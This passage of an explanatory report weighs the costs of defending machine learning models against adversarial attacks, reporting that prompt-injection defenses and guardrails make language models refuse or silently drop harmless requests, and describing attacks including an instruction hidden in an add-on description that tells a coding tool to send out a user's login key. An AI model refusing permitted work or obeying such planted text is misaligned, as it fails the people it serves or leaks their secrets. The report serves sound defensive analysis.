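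A one-step search would only double the computation needed for training, but it can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the simplest one-step method produced a model with 84.89% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The most robust one-step model reached 42.43% robust accuracy but only 79.81% clean accuracy, so a team that checked only clean accuracy would have picked the model with no robustness.

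The best results also need much longer training. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper, Wu, Song and colleagues trained their strongest model on images of only 32 by 32 pixels for 10,000 epochs, or rounds of training. At the reported speed, this would have taken about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips if each epoch covered 50,000 images, the size of the original training set.

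### What robust training does to accuracy

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photos of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy by running AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and letting it change each color value by at most eight steps. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists robust accuracy of 43.21% for a 2020 model and 70.69% for a 2023 model.

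Much of the improvement came from extra training photos that researchers generated with diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators. Huang and colleagues compare robust models trained on different numbers of generated photos. WideResNet and ViT are two types of image network.

| Generated photos | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
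| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, with Huang and colleagues' method | ViT-B/2 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The networks and the length of training also differ, so the extra photos do not account for the whole rise. Two of the models use the same network, but the one with 20 million photos trained six times as long. For the model in the last row, Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to imitate the diffusion model's internal representation of each photo.

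Wu and colleagues used a larger ViT to reach 95.76% accuracy on ordinary photos (clean accuracy) and 74.97% on attacked photos (robust accuracy). Strong recent models thus misclassify about 5% of ordinary photos and about 25% of attacked ones.

Papers on robust training seldom state what an ordinary model would have achieved, so a manager who reads that a robust model has 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether the defense lowered accuracy by two points or ten. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary models. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 classifies 99.5% of photos correctly. The robust models fell short of it by 12.0 points on average, and the ten most robust by 5.9.

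That comparison overstates how much robust training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary model also has a better network. Against ordinary models with the same or a similar network, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, which has larger photos. The ImageNet tests, however, allowed only half as large a change to each color value.

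Accuracy falls because a robust model has to ignore differences that an attacker could fake. Suppose a bank assumes that applicants may overstate their income by up to 10%. Its model then can't distinguish an honest $55,000 from an inflated $50,000, so it has to rely less on income even when the applicant is honest. If people who really earn $55,000 repay more often than those who earn $50,000, the model loses useful information. Similarly, fine textures in photos help identify an object but are easy to alter. Huang and colleagues found that robust training made a model's internal features less diverse, which fits this explanation.

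The data scientist can adjust the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to some extent. A common version of robust training has a setting that controls how much weight is given to resisting attacks. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy was highest at 3, so raising the setting further lowered both. The loss of accuracy is also smaller if the attacker is assumed to be weaker. In the one-step experiments, the method that was most robust when attackers could change each color value by up to eight steps reached 89.02% clean and 76.14% robust accuracy when the limit was two.

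More data and larger models have narrowed the gap but may not close it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 leveled off near 90%, partly because some altered images fool people too. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), earlier work suggests that scaling up existing robust training is highly inefficient.

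Accuracy percentages measured on photos do not apply to a credit model, which works on a table of figures. To measure its own loss of accuracy, a bank would have to train the model with and without the defense and compare the results. The bank also could not easily generate 50 million realistic loan records.

### Other defenses that change the model or its training data

Certified defenses can be slow to run. Randomized smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies, for instance, needs 1,000 predictions per input. That may not matter to a bank with a few hundred applications a day, but it would matter to a service that screens every card payment. Huang and colleagues write that certified defenses often add significant computation at run time or resist actual attacks less well than robust training does.

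Differentially private training caps each record's contribution separately, which takes more memory and time than handling a batch as a whole. It also adds noise, which lowers accuracy, especially when epsilon is small or there are few records to average the noise out. Accuracy tends to drop most on rare cases, because the method limits what a model can learn from any handful of records. A bank with millions of similar loans might lose little accuracy, while a hospital studying a few hundred patients with a rare disease could lose most of its model's usefulness.

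It is often unknown how long backdoor defenses take to run or how much they reduce accuracy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 such defenses from leading conferences and found that papers rarely gave the running time and that fewer than half reported accuracy on clean data.

### Harmless requests that defended language models refuse or drop

Some prompt injection defenses retrain a language model on examples of attacks. The model may learn what attacks usually look like rather than what makes them harmful. In many training examples, for instance, the malicious instruction comes near the end of the prompt. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether position affects refusals by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counting how often the model refused each. The experiment covered two defenses,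 StruQ and SecAlign, on two openly available models.

| Model and defense | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defense | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defense | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With StruQ, Llama 3's accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Prompts with two unrelated exam questions are also unusual, although many people ask an assistant for two things at once.

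Li and colleagues also tested five guardrails on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Four guardrails rejected more than half of the prompts. Removing the words reduced rejections by 1 to 30 percentage points, so the words explained only some of the rejections. Two guardrails also rejected about 65% of the harmless prompts in a separate set without added trigger words. Meta's PromptGuard 2 did best, rejecting 11.5% of the 113 prompts with the words and 1.7% without them. A team that tried one of the worst guardrails could easily conclude that all guardrails are unusable.

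A defended model may also leave something out of its answer without saying so. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a test for such omissions. In one example, the user asks for a list of all universities in a document that contains the planted question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the planted question answers "California", one that treats it as ordinary text adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The test measures security as the share of cases in which the model does not obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which the model does not ignore it.

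None of the 48 combinations of model, settings and defense scored high on both fidelity and security across 1,168 examples. Without a defense, Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. The SecAlign defense raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%.

The drop in fidelity makes SecAlign look worse than it was. Obeying a planted question does not lower a model's fidelity score, because the model has not ignored the question. With SecAlign, the share of answers that treated the planted text as part of the document rose from 57.1% to 70.1%, so the defended model did its task correctly more often under attack. SecAlign is likely to hurt systems that seldom face attacks but often handle harmless text that resembles an instruction, such as emails full of requests.

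Further training can recover some of the lost fidelity. Hermon and colleagues trained a smaller SecAlign model further, rewarding it for keeping planted text. On editing tasks, which this training did not include, the share of planted text that the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still obeyed such text less than 1% of the time.

How cautious a defense should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *α* be the probability that a suspicious sentence is malicious, *C*₁ the cost of dropping a harmless sentence and *C*₂ the cost of obeying a malicious one. Hermon and colleagues show that dropping the sentence is better when *α* is greater than *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂). For a bank's assistant that can move money, *C*₁ might be $100 and *C*₂ $9,900, so it should drop any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. For a translation tool where the two costs are equal,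 the threshold is 50%. A supplier that sells both customers the same fixed threshold will suit at most one of them.

### Delays, tokens and unfinished tasks

Defenses that call a language model again to check an agent's work are slow. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports on a defense that reruns parts of a task to see whether outside text has influenced the agent. On harmless tasks, the defense raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and token use to 2.5 times the undefended level. Tokens are the units of text by which providers usually charge. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compares several defenses, the slowest of which took up to three times as long as an undefended agent.

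Systems that isolate untrusted text from the rest of the agent can be even slower. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested two such designs and measured delays ten to a hundred times those of an undefended agent. These delays were measured under attack, so they may differ on ordinary tasks. A bank might accept them when checking invoices overnight, but probably not in a live chat with a client.

Some defenses add almost no delay. One of the simplest puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, but the comparison in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* found that this added negligible security. Two defenses that restrict which tools an agent may use ran faster than the undefended agent. They may have been faster partly because the agent could not finish some tasks, since the same comparison concludes that robust defenses involve either long delays or "aggressive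 service denial".

Newer results are more encouraging. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, which blocks a single suspicious process or connection and lets the agent look for another way to finish. The share of tasks completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across four models. *MINE* (2026) describes a defense that passes on only the evidence relevant to the user's question. Without an attack, accuracy was 92.22%, compared with 92.51% for the undefended system. Both teams tested their own defenses, and both papers date from November 2026, so an independent team may yet find larger performance losses.

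*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four existing defenses against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in what an agent stores for later. Without an attack, none of them detectably reduced accuracy, though the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points. They increased token use by 0% to 4.5%. Two of the defenses never intervened, so their low overhead doesn't show that they would stop an attack. Another withheld at least one stored memory in 14.9% of questions, and an audit found that only two of 50 such removals were justified.

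### Why a team that rents a model cannot retrain it

Robust training, StruQ and SecAlign all adjust a model's parameters. A company that rents a language model sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, but never receives the parameters, so it cannot calculate gradients or change the model. Some providers let customers train a version of the model on their own examples, but the provider still runs the training, and the customer cannot inspect the result.

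Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, note that engineers who build on another company's model cannot benefit from a defense that requires retraining. They add that such training is expensive and needs repeating as new attacks appear. They were promoting their own framework, which needs no retraining, but their point about access is still valid.

As Pan and colleagues found, most teams that build agents do not change the model's parameters. The accuracy lost through robust training is therefore the provider's concern. The team that rents the model has to weigh the delays and wrongly rejected requests from guardrails, or the tasks an agent cannot finish when its access is limited. The provider's defenses may also make the model drop harmless text without the team knowing. A company that downloads an open model can retrain it, but then has to keep the defense up to date itself.

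### How long defenses last

Many published defenses did well in their developers' tests but later failed under adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. According to Huang and colleagues, RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image models, excludes two categories of defense partly because adaptive attacks have broken them so often.

Many developers do not run this test. Abad and colleagues found that developers had considered an adaptive attacker for only about 58% of the 183 backdoor defenses. Developers had tested more than 73% of the 183 defenses on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler dataset of handwritten digits. Abad and colleagues tested 16 defenses under varied conditions. On ImageNet, only one stopped nearly all the backdoor attacks while keeping clean accuracy reasonably high, at roughly 66% to 80%. The others let attacks through or severely reduced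 the model's accuracy, though some might have done better with settings chosen for ImageNet's larger photos.

A weak test can also make a defense look better than it is. The most robust one-step model described earlier scored 51.31% against one common attack but 42.43% against AutoAttack.

Claims about prompt injection defenses are similarly hard to compare. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classified attacks by nine characteristics, such as whether the user can see the instruction, and examined nine benchmarks. Most benchmarks covered only a small part of the range of attacks, and 13% of the possible pairs of characteristics appeared in none of them. A defense that stops nearly every attack on one benchmark may do much worse on another. Hermon and colleagues used only attacks that did not adapt to the defense, so SecAlign's 99.3% security could be lower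 against attacks that do.

This record discourages investment because managers can't tell which of several hundred defenses will last, so they have some reason to wait. Staff have to learn a defense, build it and persuade colleagues to accept a less accurate model before anyone knows how long it will work. If a new attack defeats the defense a year later, the organization has lost that work, and honest customers still get the less accurate model. The failure may also go unnoticed, since accuracy on ordinary inputs does not change.

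Companies buy ordinary security software even though it also needs constant updates, but the supplier usually provides them. A data scientist who has built a defense from a research paper has to follow the literature and repair the defense alone. A defense that experts can break may still be worth keeping if most attackers are not experts.

Some defenses have held up better. Robust training in its present form dates from 2017 and is still among the most effective methods on standard image benchmarks. Limiting access is also less fragile because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

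### A shortage of papers or of usable defenses

If few defenses last, more research on them might help. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers among the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, or about 1.24 attack papers per defense paper. The ratio was 2.1 at security conferences and close to even at AI conferences.

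Zhang argues that researchers have stronger incentives to publish attacks than defenses. An attack needs to succeed only once, perhaps against one version of one model, but reviewers expect a defense to work on many models, resist attackers who adapt to it, and preserve accuracy and speed.

Zhang acknowledges that the count covers only the papers these 16 reviews cite, not the whole field. It also depends heavily on the choice of reviews. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers. One review of a single type of attack supplied 172 of the attack papers and five of the defense papers, and without it the totals would be 615 and 558. If a review of certified defenses were left out instead, the totals would be 768 and 401, a much larger imbalance.

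Zhang also considers the objection that there is a shortage of usable defenses rather than of papers. On this view, organizations leave defenses out because they are hard to build into real systems, slow those systems down or require changes to equipment and routines, and more papers would not solve these problems. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas but replies that the public still needs open research, because defenses that companies keep private do not add to shared knowledge.

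The objection seems the stronger explanation for the practitioners in the interviews. Sixteen reviews alone cover 518 defense papers, so a shortage of research does not explain why the participants in the study by Mink and colleagues lacked defenses. They wanted a software package or a cloud function. Published code is evidently not enough either, since about 80% of the backdoor papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed came with source code. An engineer also needs to know how long a defense takes to run and how it affects a model that is not under attack, and the papers often omit this.

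### How the measurements compare with practitioners' objections

Practitioners are right to fear that robust training will reduce accuracy, but the loss on small photos has shrunk. An ordinary WideResNet, a design from 2016, classifies about 96% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly. The robust model trained without generated photos scored about 11 points lower, while the best model by Wu and colleagues came within a quarter of a point. Their model needed a larger network, generated photos and very long training to get that close, so robust training now loses less accuracy on these photos but takes more computing. Ordinary models have meanwhile reached 99.5%. On harder image collections, the accuracy loss is still large enough to justify a bank's refusal to accept it.

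The same objection is weak against query monitoring or access limits. For language models, its strength depends on the product. One guardrail rejected fewer than 2% of a set of harmless prompts, and another rejected 87% of the same set.

When practitioners complained about time, they mostly meant their own deadlines, and none of these experiments measured how many hours an engineer needs to install a defense. The *K* + 1 multiple applies to computation, and a company can rent more machines. The complaint about staff time therefore remains plausible but untested. It is probably most serious for robust training and least serious for a query cap.

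Some prompt injection defenses slow agents by a factor of two or far more, but others now add almost no delay. Several of the most favorable measurements appeared between September and November 2026, after most of the interviews and surveys of practitioners, so few respondents could have considered them.

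## Records of real attacks and the case that defenses are unnecessary

Whether a defense is worth adopting depends on how often people attack the model and how much damage they do. The case against defenses is that real criminals seem to get past machine learning systems with simple tricks, and the attacks studied in research papers rarely appear in incident records. But most organizations do not look for such attacks, so they may be missing from the records because they went undetected.

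### How phishers get past a detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. Several of them worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures as of August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The research firm Gartner had predicted in 2020 that about 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, but there is no sign of attacks on that scale in the database.

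They then obtained the logs of a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known sites. In July 2022 the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were merely unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

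The 100 suspicious pages used simple tricks, and some used several at once. Phishers changed the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23), cropped it (20) or stretched it (11). They also left out the name (16) or the logo (13). Phishers have used similar tricks against text recognition software for decades, and none requires computing a gradient. Robust training against tiny changes in color would hardly help, because removing a logo is a much larger change.

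In a 2021 contest, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winning team of two needed only 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others scored. The third-place contestant, working alone, took 12 days and 608 queries. All three people relied on their knowledge of web pages.

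Researchers often measure an attack's effort in queries, but here the attack with fewer queries took far more working time. The contest also shows that a query cap can fail. The third-place contestant averaged about 50 queries a day, so a daily limit of several hundred would not have stopped them. Real phishers usually have a harder task, since they get no score back. To test a page against the commercial detector, they would have to subscribe to the company's product, load the page and wait to see whether it ended up on a blocklist.

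### Systems that outsiders cannot reach

An attacker needs some access to a model or its data, and many AI systems give outsiders none. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what people outside the company could access in one of their AI projects. A quarter said that outsiders could not see the training data, send inputs, see outputs or obtain the model. The table shows how many systems met the usual conditions for each attack.

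| Attack | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion with a copy of the model | 4.1% |
| Backdoor | 4.7% |
| Poisoning through direct access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Evasion without a copy of the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | 37.3% |

These percentages are out of all 271 respondents, including the roughly one quarter who left at least one question about access blank, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. The sample was not random, and respondents could only describe the access they knew about.

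Grosse and colleagues conclude that all the attacks are possible in practice, but researchers often assume the attacker can do more than is realistic. In most of the poisoning studies they considered, for instance, the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data, which few of the respondents' systems would allow. They suggest the small number of vulnerable systems may help explain why so few incidents are known.

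That explanation fits poisoning and backdoors better than the other attacks. More than a third of the systems were open to evasion, model stealing or membership inference. About 24% allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for many recent evasion methods. Poisoning may also be easier than it appears from the table. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, about 42% took some of it from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it before they collected it. Nearly half of all respondents adapted models that somebody else had trained, and such a model may already contain a backdoor.

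People who knew more about AI security were no more likely to run closed systems. How open a system is probably depends on what the product is for, so a closed system is not evidence that anyone weighed the risk. A company with a closed system may be safe by accident, and it could lose that protection if it later offered the model to customers.

The argument that attackers lack access is particularly strong in network intrusion detection, where a model inspects traffic and alerts staff to suspicious connections. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) describes what an attacker would have to do to evade such a model. The model works on figures such as packet lengths and connection times, which the system calculates internally, where outsiders cannot reach them. An attacker would therefore have to alter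 the network packets and work out how each alteration changes those figures.

Altering an attack's network traffic to evade a detection model is difficult. The attacker does not know which features the model uses, and altering one often alters others. The receiving computer discards packets with faulty headers, and changing a packet's contents may disable the attack it carries. Some features describe how the target computer replies, which the attacker does not control. The attacker can hardly experiment either, because the alerts go to the security staff. An insider could get around many of these obstacles, but elShehaby and Matrawy argue that someone with that much access could simply use trial and error.

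They weigh this unlikely threat against the drawbacks of defenses, which slow detection, lengthen training, lower accuracy, and require specialist staff and constant upkeep. They also found that regular retraining on recent traffic can weaken attacks, even when the training data contains no adversarial inputs. An organization that already retrains its model to keep up with changes in traffic gets this protection without extra work.

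elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) take the argument further in a later paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. They call existing defenses such as robust training effective but computationally demanding, and ask whether a better choice of model could replace them. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that small networks with few input features were harder to fool than deep ones. A simple network even beat deeper networks that had undergone robust training. On ordinary traffic, a network with one hidden layer and 30 features did almost as well as the deepest network with all 123 features. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.995 compared with 0.998, and it trained in 8 seconds instead of 37.

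These results come from one dataset and from attacks that change the model's input figures directly, which the researchers consider unrealistic. Simpler models were also not always safer, since some networks were easier to fool with 12 features than with 30. A team would have to test its model under attack to find the right design, and few practitioners do that. The argument also does not apply to the bank from the earlier examples, whose clients type in the figures themselves and see the resulting score.

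### The system around the model

Even a publicly accessible model is seldom an attacker's only obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of protection that a spammer has to get past at Facebook. The first blocks bots and scripts, so it should stop rapid automated queries. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third looks for behavior unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using the kind of image or text model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer does not learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

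Facebook's design makes an attack take more work, but the case study does not measure how much spam still gets through. Facebook is also one of the largest internet companies in the world, and a bank that puts a credit model behind a simple login page has much less protection around the model.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers judge defenses strictly and attacks leniently. One of their examples is a 2023 paper about a hospital employee who wants to open a patient's record without alerting a model that looks for unusual access. The employee is assumed to know how the model works internally. In a more difficult version, the employee also knows about 30% of the week's record accesses, or roughly 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140.

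They also tested how well a defender could detect an attack during its preparation. The attacker could send small photos to an image model and see its answers. Without monitoring, the attacker fooled the model in all 100 trials, after 63 queries on average. The researchers then added Blacklight, a detector that raises an alarm when recent queries are too similar. It caught the attacker in 76 of 100 trials, and in 87 when the model was also robustly trained. Most of the protection came from monitoring, which does not change the model's predictions.

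Blacklight raised no false alarms on over 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands. A bank might get some, because an honest applicant who corrects a typing error sends two nearly identical applications. A patient attacker can evade the detector by sending enough harmless queries between the attack queries or by using several accounts. An attacker can also build a copy of the model from ordinary-looking queries and attack the copy in private. Eykholt and colleagues accept that monitoring may only slow an attacker down, but the delay gives the defender time to respond. They argue for protecting the whole system rather than relying on a hardened model.

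Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 public exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples when many attacks that were more common already got past detection. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale. The researcher Battista Biggio replied that research on adversarial examples had exposed some designs as much less secure than others.

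Apruzzese and colleagues think companies and researchers had different attackers in mind. Companies worry about mass campaigns, while many researchers assume an attacker who makes a few careful attempts. Mass campaigns are easier to detect because they give Sophos thousands of samples to study, whereas a bank has almost nothing to notice in a single altered loan application.

### Attacks that nobody would notice

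Incident records include only attacks that somebody noticed, recognized as attacks and reported. None of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored a deployed model for attacks, and in the survey of 139 people described earlier, only five reported what looked like an attack on a model. A company that discovers an attack has reasons not to disclose it. A keyword search can also miss an incident that a journalist described simply as fraud.

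The phishing study is also limited, because the researchers examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain. An adversarial example that fully succeeded would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence only about attacks that partly succeeded.

The researchers also could not be sure how anyone had made the 100 pages, since only the phishers know that. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded in a 2023 poster that "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients" and added that nobody can prove it yet. Criminals can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the most promising ones. The finished file might look much like one made with gradients or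 by a lucky guess.

Blurring a logo to get past a detector is evasion, even if the phisher knows no mathematics. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) cites analyses of real phishing pages as evidence that detectors are prone to evasion. The logs therefore support the conclusion that robust training against tiny changes would have stopped few of these phishers, but not the broader claim that attackers do not target models.

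Some cases have better documentation. ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, includes four that Eykholt and colleagues discuss:

- **Face recognition in China.** In 2018, two fraudsters turned high-definition photos into lifelike moving faces with a deepfake app. They used a modified phone to feed these past the camera into a face recognition system. With the false identities, their shell company issued fake tax invoices.
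- **Proofpoint's email filter.** Researchers at another company noticed that Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the emails it scanned. They sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores and used the copy to design messages that evaded the filter.
- **Kaspersky's malware detector.** Kaspersky's own researchers trained a copy of the detector on its answers and used the copy to create malware that it missed.
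- **Clearview AI.** A misconfigured server exposed the face recognition company's source code and passwords, which an attacker could have used to get at its models.

Only the Chinese case was a crime. The Proofpoint and Kaspersky tests show that outsiders could have evaded working filters, but not that any criminal did. The Clearview case was a data leak, which ordinary security should have prevented. However, a public collection will contain more tests than crimes, because researchers publish their successful attacks and criminals do not.

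### Whether prompt injection changes the picture

Most arguments against defenses depend on the premise that attacking a model is difficult, but prompt injection requires only a sentence that the model will read. An assistant that only a company's employees can use is still exposed if it reads emails from outsiders. If real attackers prefer methods that take little effort, as Apruzzese and colleagues maintain, prompt injection should appeal to them.

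*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) examined seven AI tools that many programmers use, most of which can edit files or run commands. These tools can connect to add-ons made by other people, and the model reads a description of each add-on to learn how to use it. An attacker can hide an instruction in that description, which the user may never see. The instruction might be to read the user's private login key and send it to another add-on before returning a result.

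Huang and colleagues found that protection varied widely. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while the code editor Cursor was highly susceptible to several versions of the attack. Cursor asks users to approve commands, but people who approve dozens in a row may stop reading them. An earlier flaw in Cursor, known as MCPoison, let an attacker keep running commands on a user's computer after the user approved an add-on's configuration once.

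Flaws and demonstrations of this kind show that an attack is possible, but not how many people have lost data or money. The best evidence Huang and colleagues cite on this is a statement by Microsoft's Security Response Center that indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in real incidents. Microsoft is in a good position to know, but it also sells protection against prompt injection. As cited, the statement includes no count, and a center that receives reports of flaws may hear more from researchers than from victims.

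Prompt injection has therefore weakened the argument that attacks are too difficult more than the argument that losses are rare. For an assistant that reads strangers' documents and can reach sensitive accounts, the greater ease of attack is enough to justify limits on access, because the limits are easy to impose and the possible loss is large. Prompt injection does not increase the risk to a model that predicts sales from a company's own records.

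A prompt injection should also be easier to recognize afterward than a computed change to an image, because the malicious instruction is often readable text. But companies can only recognize it afterward if they keep the text, and in the spring 2026 survey of CISOs described earlier, only 31% said their companies logged and monitored prompts.

### When a defense pays for itself

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that defenders compare the cost of a defense with the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do. Few researchers provide the numbers for this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences and found that 27% did not mention cost. Only three gave an amount in dollars, according to the team's conference slides.

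The comparison itself is simple. A defense pays for itself if the losses it prevents in a year exceed what it costs in a year:

*a* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *n* × *e*

- *a* is the number of attacks a year that would succeed without the defense.
- *L* is the loss from each attack, and *r* is the share of that loss the defense prevents.
- *C* is the yearly cost of building and running the defense.
- *n* is the number of extra errors the defense causes in a year, and *e* is the cost of each.

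Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the break-even point, the number of attacks a year above which the defense is worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack on the bank's credit model costs $1 million. The bank is considering robust training, which would make the model less accurate, and query monitoring, which would not.

| | Robust training | Query monitoring |
|---|---|---|
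| Building and running it | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra errors | 10,000 at $20 each = $200,000 | None |
| Total yearly cost | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss prevented per attack | 50% = $500,000 | 30% = $300,000 |
| Break-even point | 0.6 attacks a year | About 0.17 attacks a year |

Robust training saves the bank money if it would otherwise suffer more than one successful attack every 20 months, while for monitoring the threshold is one every six years. Two thirds of the cost of robust training comes from the extra errors it causes, so cheaper software would not change the result much.

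The bank could also combine query monitoring with robust training. If it already monitors queries, each attack costs it $700,000 instead of $1 million. If robust training halves the remaining loss, it saves $350,000 per attack, so adding it is worthwhile only above about 0.86 attacks a year. Between 0.17 and 0.86 attacks a year, the bank does best with monitoring alone. A data scientist is then right to refuse to give up accuracy for robust training, but having no defense still costs the bank more than monitoring would.

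A defense that reduces accuracy can be a poor choice even for a model under constant attack, such as a card fraud filter. Suppose that fraudsters get past the filter 20 times a year and take $50,000 each time, for a total of $1 million. With the same costs and percentages, monitoring saves $300,000 and costs $50,000. Robust training then saves another $350,000 and costs $300,000, so it is only just worthwhile. If the filter handled ten times as many payments and robust training caused ten times as many errors, those errors would cost $2 million a year, twice the loss from fraud.

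By contrast, outsiders cannot query an internal sales forecast and would gain little by manipulating it. An employee might falsify the sales figures to look better, perhaps once in 20 years at a cost of $200,000. The expected loss is then $10,000 a year, and monitoring would cost $50,000 to save $3,000 of it. Even if attacks were ten times as common, monitoring would save only $30,000. A rough estimate of the risk is therefore enough to show that the company can safely do without either defense.

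The decision is harder for the credit model because it depends on whether the bank faces one attack a decade or one a year. A bank that has never looked for attacks cannot know which. The calculation also assumes that a defense keeps working, but many published defenses have stopped working.

### How to tell rare attacks from unseen ones

A company that monitors its model for a year and finds no attacks has only weak evidence that attacks are rare. If attacks happen at random at a steady rate of *a* per year, the probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*aT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.6 attacks per year, the company would need about five years without an attack, and for a rate below 0.17, about 18 years. These periods assume that monitoring catches every attack, and they double if it catches only half.

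Companies could find out much faster by pooling their results. If 100 similar banks monitored their credit models for a year and found no attacks, they could be 95% confident that the average rate was below 0.03 attacks per bank per year. Even if their monitoring caught only 30% of attacks, the limit would be 0.1, still below the break-even point for monitoring in the example. The banks would have to report how many models they monitored as well as how many attacks they found. The AI Incident Database counts reported incidents but not the systems that had none, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

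The banks would also have to measure how many attacks their monitoring misses. Testers could plant attacks without telling the staff who watch for them. If staff caught 15 of 50 planted attacks and three real ones, the total number of real attacks would be around ten. The estimate is more reliable the more closely the planted attacks resemble real ones, so testers should include crude tricks as well as computed changes.

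Analysts should check some of the model's confident decisions, since the most successful attacks would be among them. A bank could draw a random sample of approved loans, compare the applications with pay slips and tax records, and look for clusters among the later defaults. A security company could examine pages that its detector passed but users later reported as phishing.

In their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples, which could help investigators tell whether an attacker computed a change or guessed it. The distinction would matter to the bank mainly when choosing between robust training and stricter checks on applicants' documents.

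As more companies begin to monitor, their findings should also help show whether attacks on models are rare or have gone unseen. If attacks are rare, companies should still find few, even where testers have shown that the monitoring works. If they have gone unseen, discoveries should rise soon after monitoring begins, especially in systems that strangers can query and profit from fooling.

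## Defenses that were deployed and rules that require them

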